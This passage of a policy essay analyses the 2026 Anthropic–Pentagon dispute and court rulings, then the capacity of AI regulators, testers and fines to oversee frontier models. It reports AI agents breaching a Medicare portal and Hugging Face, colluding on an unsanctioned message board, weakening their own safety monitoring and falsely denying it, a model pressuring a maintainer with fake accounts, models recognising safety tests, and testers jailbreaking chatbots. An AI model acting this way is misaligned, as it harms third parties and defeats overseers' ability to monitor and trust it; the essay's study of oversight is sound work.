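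Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that it "cannot in good conscience" agree to the terms. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in either disputed use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two sides were arguing about who would set the rule, not about any planned operation.

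On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude for payroll. Both men still expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement.

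Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It was narrower than his announcement, excluding Anthropic only from the Pentagon's supply chain. Michael's memo calling Anthropic a hostile party had provided the justification. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it had red lines, among them mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI published parts of the contract. In the first version, the weapons clause applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud, keep its own safety systems on, and involve staff with security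 clearances.

Critics objected that a promise to follow existing rules added little, and OpenAI reopened the contract within days. The revised terms forbade intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted the company had rushed the announcement.

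Amodei had already attacked the deal in a staff memo that a news site later published. He called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. His judgement should be discounted because he was writing about a rival on the day it replaced his company. His complaint fits the first weapons clause better than the revised surveillance clause. Agencies can often lawfully buy data that they would need a warrant to collect, so the clause's ban on using purchased data restricts conduct that the law may allow.

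The Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to one of the two limits it had refused Anthropic. The wording may explain the difference, since a limit on "intentional" surveillance leaves room for data that the military gathers by accident. The companies' behavior may also explain it, because OpenAI accepted the principle of lawful use from the start, while Anthropic initially rejected it. Either explanation suggests that the content of the limit was not the main obstacle.

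OpenAI's arrangement also gives it more practical control than Anthropic had. OpenAI runs its own filters in the cloud, so it can block a request while a soldier is waiting for the answer. Anthropic handed over a finished model that it could not monitor or switch off.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It sued in federal court in San Francisco over 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law that Congress first passed in 2010. It brought its challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress lets only that court review exclusions under section 4713 of the act.

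In early rulings, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals judges, who weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

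Lin gave her full decision on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk. On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

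Some of the disagreement comes from the statutes. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use. The 2018 definition mentions no adversary, and "otherwise manipulate" is broader than "otherwise subvert".

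Anthropic argued that "manipulate" still implied bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, describes the majority's answer. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Both definitions concern "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so it controls how the product works and declines to allow certain uses.

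The text gives this reading some support, because Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others need no malice. But people usually read a catch-all phrase in light of the words before it, and sabotage always involves bad intent. Henderson concluded that Congress had been aiming at "nefarious actors" who use deception. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues similarly from the legislative record that Congress described different threats from the ones the court derived from dictionary definitions.

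Henderson also objected that, under the majority's definition, manipulation becomes a certainty rather than a risk whenever a contractor is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Suppose a firm sells the army mapping software with a licence for ten users, and the program locks out the eleventh. The firm has controlled how its product works and declined to allow a use. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the firm was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would work. But judges defer heavily to the Pentagon on such questions, so the definition would no longer restrain it much. OpenAI's cloud filters could fit the majority's reading as easily as Claude's training does.

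### Speech or contract

The two statutes cannot explain why the courts disagreed about the Constitution. Both courts accepted that Anthropic's public statements on AI safety were protected speech and that the government had seriously harmed the company, but they disagreed about whether the statements had caused the harm.

Katsas found no connection between Anthropic's advocacy and the Pentagon's action. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," he wrote. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he points out that Anthropic had argued for restrictions since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract. When Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when he turned down the contract term.

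Lin interpreted the events of those weeks differently. The limits had been in place for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had called them a security risk. The private negotiations had also stayed polite. Officials first mentioned a supply chain designation after the dispute reached the newspapers. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also told Lin that its real fear was a secretly altered model, whatever the contract allowed. She took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by signing.

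The timing does not show whether the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal or to its criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February refused the contract and was also public criticism. The documents and the breadth of the measures are better evidence. A wish to protect military systems could explain removing Claude from them, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop using it or why the army's boot supplier would have had to. Lin was reviewing those wider orders, and her finding that they were retaliatory is persuasive. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, for which a contractual explanation is more plausible, though Michael's complaints about the press count somewhat against it.

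The judges also drew different lessons from past incidents. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on Claude's past refusals of tasks for government users and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude's use in a military operation overseas. In Lin's account, the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the overseas operation, but nobody at Anthropic tried to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection.

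The government's explanation of the danger changed too. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off in the middle of an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had given evidence that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it, he spoke only of the risk in future updates. At the appeal hearing in May, Katsas set aside the "kill switch" question and said that the Pentagon's concern about an unpredictable model remained (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). That concern is reasonable, but it applies to every frontier model. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. It argued that Anthropic was different because the company had lost the government's trust.

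The courts also differed over notice. Lin found no emergency that could justify acting before hearing from Anthropic. The 2018 law allows the Pentagon to delay notice in urgent national security cases. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary with all its judges. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warned that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Samuel Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018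 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, even though Lin found the parallel designation unlawful.

### Whether a company may decline to sell

Almost everyone in the dispute accepted that a company can turn down the government's business. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's policies, backed the Pentagon in court, but he agrees in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business." Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

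The Defense Production Act is an exception to this freedom. It gives the government a legal way to obtain a product it badly needs when nobody is willing to sell it, using powers that Congress granted and can withdraw. No court had to decide whether the act would also let a president remove a model's restrictions, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, defended Anthropic against charges that it was undemocratic, hypocritical and naive. The charge that it was undemocratic is a weak objection to refusing a sale. Voters chose a president to command the armed forces, but their choice did not oblige every citizen with a useful skill to work for him. He remained free to buy from somebody else, build his own system or ask Congress for new powers.

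The charge would be stronger if the government had no other supplier. Only a few companies can train a frontier model. If all of them refused the same military use, their executives would in effect be deciding defence policy, even though each company had made a private business decision. The Pentagon was far from that position in February 2026. Hegseth had told Amodei that there were many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the break with Anthropic.

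The government's freedom to choose another supplier also limits what a refusal can achieve. Anthropic's limits applied only to Claude, so they could not stop the military from using another model for surveillance. The refusal did draw public attention to the terms, and that attention was one reason OpenAI had to improve its own. But a contract with one supplier can serve as a red line on the state only until the state finds another supplier willing to do what the first refused.

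### Whether it may sell with conditions

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, argued that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should govern the military. He added that a reasonable-sounding contract term can hide a policy choice. People may agree that they dislike "autonomous" weapons but disagree about which weapons the word covers. For example, an officer might pick out an enemy truck and launch a drone that loses its radio link and, ten minutes later, has to select the right truck from three similar ones. A company that writes "no autonomous weapons" into a contract, and later says what the words mean, helps decide how the military fights.

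The phrase "mass surveillance of Americans" raises similar problems. An agency that reads a foreign suspect's messages will also read replies from Americans, and it is unclear how many replies would make this mass surveillance. The answer matters to the intelligence services, and a chief executive has no public mandate to decide it.

Luckey is right that vague terms give power to whoever interprets them. But "any lawful use" does not remove the vagueness, because Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and officials decide what is appropriate. His argument supports defining the terms carefully and letting a court or arbitrator settle disputes better than it supports a supplier having no terms at all. The Pentagon was also free to reject Anthropic's two terms, but it had accepted them for as long as it had used Claude.

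Luckey's objection is stronger against the exception for surveillance than against the one for targeting. When Amodei said that Claude was too unreliable to choose human targets, he was doing what an aircraft maker does when it sets a maximum load. The seller knows the product's weaknesses, and the customer ought to listen. His case on surveillance rested partly on a view about what a democracy should do to its own citizens. He may well be right, but he has no special expertise on that question.

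The Pentagon's practical complaint was that Anthropic's conditions could interfere with a battle. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Thayer argues that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty". A commander should not have to wait for a company's decision during a battle, but the need to call arose because Anthropic offered to make exceptions, and that flexibility made it look more like a participant in military decisions. Under a flat ban, commanders would know before the battle that they needed a different tool.

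The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeal judges that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios. This is a fair worry about a supplier that can revise its own policy, but an ordinary contract could deal with most of it. The parties could fix the restrictions for the length of the contract, so that Anthropic could not add any partway through. The Pentagon already tests each new Claude model before using it, and could reject any that had begun to refuse tasks it needed.

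Critics who call Anthropic hypocritical for asking for regulation and then defying a government order confuse an official's demand with a law. Anthropic had asked legislatures for public rules that would bind every developer, whereas Hegseth was asking one supplier to sign a contract. The company also let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and kept its two exceptions throughout, so its refusal was not a sudden turn to pacifism.

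A better version of this criticism concerns Anthropic's record on voluntary commitments. In the same month that it defied the Pentagon, the company dropped its promise to pause training, partly because its rivals would carry on. Its limits on military use had the same weakness, since rivals could carry on without them, as OpenAI showed within hours. Anthropic could answer that the stakes were very different, because defying the Pentagon risked its government business and pausing training risked its place at the frontier. That is a sensible calculation, but it makes the limits on military use look less like a matter of pure conscience.

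### Whether the state may punish a refusal

The technology analyst Ben Thompson took Amodei's predictions about AI at face value and argued that no state will tolerate a rival power. If a few companies control a technology that could decide wars, a government will not let them choose when it may use that technology. On this view, Anthropic was naive to expect otherwise.

This prediction has held up fairly well. The government threatened to compel Anthropic, then to ruin it, and in June it used export controls to take two of the company's models offline. A state that depends on a company may still prefer to bargain with it, and officials wanted a lot from Anthropic. In April, with the designation still in dispute, senior White House staff met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, the company's new cybersecurity model. News reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using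 the model.

Thompson's argument does much less to justify the punishment. Governments do crush their rivals, but citizens of democracies have spent centuries passing laws to restrain them. And if private control of very powerful AI threatens the state, OpenAI and Google are as much of a threat as Anthropic, however cooperative they are this year. That would be a reason for general rules on every frontier developer, not for singling out the one that refused.

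Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, instead thought it was fair for the government to end its contract with Anthropic but not to try to destroy the company. He joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Most of the government's four measures are easy to classify using his distinction.

| Measure | Whom it affected | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the Pentagon's own use of Claude | The Pentagon as a customer | Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its supplier |
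| Excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | Contractors and subcontractors on Pentagon work | The D.C. Circuit upheld this under the 2018 law; Lin found the parallel designation unlawful under the 2010 law |
| Ordering all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | The whole federal government | Lin found retaliation and a denial of due process |
| Forbidding military contractors any business with Anthropic | Private dealings unconnected with the military | Lin found no legal authority, and the government conceded that it had none |

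Any dissatisfied customer might end a contract, but only a state could attempt the ban on private dealings. Lin drew a similar distinction. A government has some extra freedom to act against people it employs or hires, because it has work to get done. She held that these measures went far beyond the government's role as an employer or customer and used the state's power over the public to make an example of one company. When she asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

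Excluding Claude from the supply chain is the hard case. Cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not remove Claude from a targeting program that another contractor had built with it, so the Pentagon had a legitimate reason to look at its other contractors' suppliers too. It could have added a clause to those contracts forbidding Claude in certain systems. Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and that nothing in the file showed anyone had seriously considered a milder measure. The exclusion also carried a label that Congress had devised with spies and saboteurs in mind. An early analysis on the legal site Lawfare accepted that Claude raised real questions about supplier reliability, but concluded that the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

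The harm was substantial while it lasted. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about doing business with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Government lawyers replied that its sales had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures in March. The company's later success came with a court order in place, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened without one.

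The episode may have deterred other suppliers from refusing the government's terms. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed their own brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. If a refusal can bring months of litigation and a presidential order, it is safer for a company to accept the terms and keep any doubts private, even if it would win in court. Officials would then hear less from the people who know best where a model fails.

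### Who should write the missing law

Under "any lawful use", much depends on what the law forbids. Congress had passed no statute specifically on either of the disputed uses. No act requires a human to approve each attack by an AI weapon. The laws of war apply to any weapon, but the requirement for human judgement comes from a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. More law governs domestic surveillance, including the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and the statutes on intelligence gathering. Legislators wrote most of those rules to control how officials collect information, and did not foresee a model that could draw new conclusions from records the government already holds or can buy.

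Supporters of the Pentagon can argue that Congress knows about AI weapons and has chosen not to ban them, so they are lawful, and a company that forbids them is replacing the legislature's judgement with its own. This argument has some merit. A firm should not be able to obtain by contract a restriction that its allies could not get through Congress, and then call it a defence of democracy.

But legislatures stay silent for many reasons, including deadlock and lack of time, so silence does not amount to approval. Congress had not told companies to accept "any lawful use" either. Hegseth announced that policy in a memo, without a vote. Because an elected president appointed him, his policy has a better claim to authority than the preferences of a company's chief executive, but a weaker one than a law that both houses have debated and that a court can apply to the government itself.

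Parnell's statement that the military wanted neither use made the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's terms harder to defend. If the Pentagon did not intend to spy on Americans in bulk, a contract term against doing so would have restricted it little. Its best reply is that accepting one supplier's moral conditions would invite others from every supplier, and that a future emergency might change its mind. That possibility is also the best argument for putting the limit somewhere the Pentagon cannot change it alone.

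Some members of Congress have proposed bills to write the two exceptions into statute. Without a statute, an American's protection from AI surveillance by the military depends partly on which company wins the contract. A statute would cover any model the military used, including one it built itself, and would leave disputed cases to judges and oversight committees instead of a company's policy team. Congress could also specify whether a supplier that openly states its conditions counts as a supply chain risk. Four federal judges have so far split evenly on that question, under two differently worded laws.

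## What companies and governments can each see, judge and stop

Even if Congress wrote clear rules for military AI, someone would have to notice a breach, judge how serious it was and stop it. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that the powers needed for this are split between states and companies. States can still regulate markets, control strategic supplies such as advanced chips, and punish firms. But a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it.

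In a review of a book on global AI governance, Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, objects to the book's repeated question of what "we" should do. He argues that those with power over AI hold different kinds of it and may have little reason to use it for a common purpose. His example of effective state power is American export controls, which have limited access to the chips that frontier models need. But a government can easily drop a control. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of some advanced models, and its successor declined to enforce the rule.

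The Fable 5 shutdown fits Chesterman's account, because officials had the power to stop the model but never showed that they could judge it. A government that wants to both judge and stop models needs all five parts of regulatory capacity: information, expertise, legal power, independence and speed.

### Staff and money

The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models. It had roughly 100 employees in May 2026 and £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

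CAISI, its American counterpart, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, though Third Way's figure is $15 million. A director hired in April lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent agency has run it since. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

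The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission. They include lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office has a whole statute to apply, so it can't assign them all to testing models.

Developers do not generally publish comparable totals for their own safety staff and spending, which leaves a gap in what regulators know, but the available figures suggest a large difference in resources. The British institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new British laboratory for biological security up to £200 million in credits for using their models. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, that is about $270 million, or 27 times the American centre's yearly budget, though the credits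 probably cost the companies less than their face value.

More money would help a public tester buy computing power and hire more people, but it would not give the tester information about what happened inside a company last month, or the right to ask for it.

### Who gets to see a model before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for testing. It released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. A small public body with good staff can therefore produce useful evidence quickly if a developer gives it access.

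Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that companies can stop cooperating with the institute at any time, and that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses. The institute also receives no information about how developers train their top models. A tester who sees only the finished model can find a dangerous answer, but may not know which odd results from training deserve a closer look.

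*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts how successive British governments preferred to regulate AI at the point of use, through existing agencies. When ChatGPT raised doubts about that approach, the government created a testing body but did not regulate the development of frontier models. A new government promised in 2024 to do so. Ritchie and colleagues recommend a flexible regulator that would set principles for the most advanced developers, but Britain had no such regulator by early December 2026. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international principles before a dedicated British bill.

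| Body | Access to models | Power to stop a release | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own safety team | Throughout training | Only if the company's leaders agree | Chief executive and board |
| UK AI Security Institute | When a developer agrees | None | Ministers |
| US centre (CAISSI) | When a developer agrees | None | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House |
| EU AI Office | Can demand it, mainly for models on the EU market | Can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine one that refuses | European Commission |
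| METR, an independent evaluator | When a developer agrees | None | Its own board |

The AI Office has the strongest legal position of the four outside bodies. Its weakness is the national authorities that share enforcement of the Act. According to Rost, only three of the 27 member states had named both of the authorities the Act requires by early 2025, and 14 missed the deadline for naming any. Those figures predate the start of enforcement in August 2026, but authorities named late have less time to hire people who understand the technology.

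### What an outside test can establish

The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. When The New York Times visited, four of the institute's experts were trying to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first but complied after they sent it thousands of automated prompts. The same team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking advice. The institute passes such results to the developers, who try to fix the fault and report back. These cases are evidence against the claim that outsiders cannot understand frontier models well enough to oversee them, at least when the task is finding faults.

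Showing that a model has no serious fault is much harder than finding one. Testers who fail to get a dangerous answer in six hours might have succeeded in seven. Rost contrasts this with nuclear inspection, where an inspector can count centrifuges and measure traces of uranium, and need not be cleverer than the people who run the plant. AI testers have nothing equivalent to count. Frontier models can also detect safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy, according to research that Rost cites, and may behave better during them. A law that gave testers full access would not remove that difficulty, which also affects the developer's own tests.

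METR met these limits when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR tentatively agreed, but more because the models' abilities were limited than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

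METR also saw examples that the public version leaves out, and these led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence for giving outside reviewers confidential access, and a reason to be careful with a safety framework that the public can judge only by what the company publishes.

METR's conclusion will also soon be out of date. If a model is safe mainly because it is not very capable, each more capable model needs a new review, and METR needs Anthropic's consent to do one.

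### The OpenAI incidents as a test of oversight

OpenAI's agents misbehaved repeatedly in 2026. The company's staff noticed first, and the order in which people found out shows how information reaches the public.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Engineers at OpenAI notice problems |
| June | An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian portal for Medicare data |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face; an internal audit at OpenAI also picks up problems |
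| August | METR publishes an investigation; OpenAI announces its first pause |
| September | The Australian government learns of the June breach |
| October | OpenAI's published list of cases reaches 19 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

OpenAI had a long head start but did not use it well. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that most of the 19 published cases dated from May or June. At least 11 weeks passed between the engineers' first observations in May and the pause OpenAI announced on 18 August. Its new system can cut off a training job's output quickly, but only after someone with authority decides to use it.

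The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed mainly interested in learning how the evaluation scored them, and less in stealing the answers. Such a finding requires the agents' own records, which METR has no legal power to demand. The UN's new scientific panel on AI, which first met in July, also examined the incidents. It can inform governments but cannot order a company to do anything.

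OpenAI could not fully explain its agents' behaviour either. On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Developers see more than anyone else, but they can misjudge what they see, especially if a model has interfered with the monitoring they rely on.

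The clearest failure of disclosure was in Australia, where the government learned of the breach of its own system about three months later. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The reporting deadlines in American state laws would not have solved the problem. New York's 72-hour rule takes effect only in January 2027, and it requires a developer to inform New York, not the foreign ministry or hospital whose computers an agent has entered.

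California's lawsuit was the first of these responses to involve a court. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath. But California sued about four months after the break-in, and a court may take years to reach a judgment. The European AI Office might have acted sooner, but its enforcement powers began on 2 August, after the attack.

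The episode supports legal duties to report more than it supports moving all safety work into government. Engineers inside the company noticed trouble months before anyone outside could have. A law could have required OpenAI to pass on their warnings, and protected an engineer who passed them on without permission.

### A government tester's own accident

The British institute had an accident during a cybersecurity test in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) says that no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and noted that the test had run with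 internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

Testers have a good reason to switch safeguards off, because they want to know what a model could do for a criminal who got around them. But leaving the model connected to the internet at the same time exposed people who had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI and the institute made similar mistakes, though on very different scales. A public body can be as careless as a private one, and testing more models would give it more chances to make such a mistake. Proposals to place government evaluators inside AI companies would therefore need containment rules for the evaluators too.

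The institute handled the aftermath well by replaying the scenario and publishing what it found, including uncomfortable results. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have improved, or they may only be better at recognising tests.

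### Independence from politicians and from the industry

The American centre's position has become less secure during 2026. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would work under Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre.

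By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and Congress had begun asking why. Critics fear that officials could soften or withhold a finding that embarrassed the industry. Others argue that a centre closer to the president could gain influence and perhaps money. Both may be right. A testing body needs political support to survive, but the public can't tell whether that support has affected its findings unless the body publishes them.

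Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force outside the centre, with Jay Clayton among its four leaders. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), it has no statutory authority. A president can create such a body in a week, and a successor can abolish it as quickly. Companies will probably still take its requests seriously while it exists, because the Fable 5 order gave them reason to.

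The British AI Security Institute also has no statutory basis. Ministers created it, renamed it within 15 months and narrowed its remit to security, leaving out bias and discrimination. It has close links to the industry. It advertises a deepening partnership with Google DeepMind and employs senior alumni of that company and OpenAI. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic when he joined. Most of these links are hard to avoid, because nearly everyone with experience of training frontier models has worked for a company that trains them. The institute's need for access to the companies' models is more worrying. If a harsh report might lead a company to withhold its next model, the institute has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody mentions the possibility.

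A developer's safety team is in a worse position than an outside body, because its employer loses money when the team recommends a delay. But every outside body is under pressure too. The institute needs the companies' permission, the American centre needs the president's favour, and METR needs developers to share their files. A legal right of access would remove the first and third of these pressures.

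### How large a fine would have to be

A regulator that can see and judge a breach still needs a penalty large enough to deter companies. As in the earlier example of two competing labs, deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. If a company gains G by breaking a rule and faces a fine of F, the rule deters it when the chance of detection is greater than G divided by F. This assumes that the company cares only about money and that detection always leads to the full fine.

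New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act. The law's heaviest duties fall on firms with revenue above $500 million, so this fine is always less than 0.2% of such a firm's yearly revenue. The EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover for a breach of the duties on general-purpose models and 7% for a prohibited practice. (It also names fixed sums, which matter only for smaller firms.) Even for a firm just above New York's revenue threshold, the 3% fine is 15 times as large as New York's, so the expected fine would be the same with a fifteenth of the chance of detection.

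The difference between the fines grows with the company's size. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, New York's fine is still $1 million, while the European ones could reach $300 million and $700 million. The table shows how likely detection must be for each fine to deter a breach.

| What the company gains from the breach | New York, $1 million | EU, 3% of turnover | EU, 7% of turnover |
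|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 50% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| $5 million | Certain detection is not enough | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| $50 million | Certain detection is not enough | 17% | 7% |
| $400 million | Certain detection is not enough | Certain detection is not enough | 57% |

A company of this size takes in $5 million in less than five hours. If breaking a reporting rule let it release a flagship model a day earlier, New York's fine would be a minor expense. The fine could still get the company to comply with a cheap duty, such as filing a form, because it would save almost nothing by refusing.

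These figures overstate how well the European system deters breaches, because they assume the maximum fine. If the AI Office imposed a tenth of the 3% fine, or $30 million, it could not deter a breach worth $50 million even if it caught every offender. The figures also understate deterrence in New York, because a developer may commit several violations, and a public finding that it hid a danger could drive away customers and lead to private lawsuits. Fines work poorly against accidents. OpenAI did not decide to attack Hugging Face, so the threat of a fine could only have encouraged it to spend more on containment beforehand.

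The chance of detection depends on the staff and access described above. A European regulator can deter the $5 million violation by finding one hidden breach in 50, but even that requires inspectors who know where to look. New York cannot make up for a small fine by hiring more inspectors, because in most rows of the table the fine would not deter the violation even if the state caught every breach.

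### Two attempts to compare whole systems of oversight

To compare systems of oversight, Rost asked the same six questions about each and graded every answer as strong, adequate, strained or failing. The paper covers software that American courts use in sentencing, the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical AI, the EU AI Act, the UK institute and companies' voluntary commitments, and uses nuclear inspection as an analogy. The results for the four systems closest to this dispute are below.

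| Question | Medical AI rules | EU AI Act | UK institute | Company commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: could the people bound by decisions accept the reasons for them? | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
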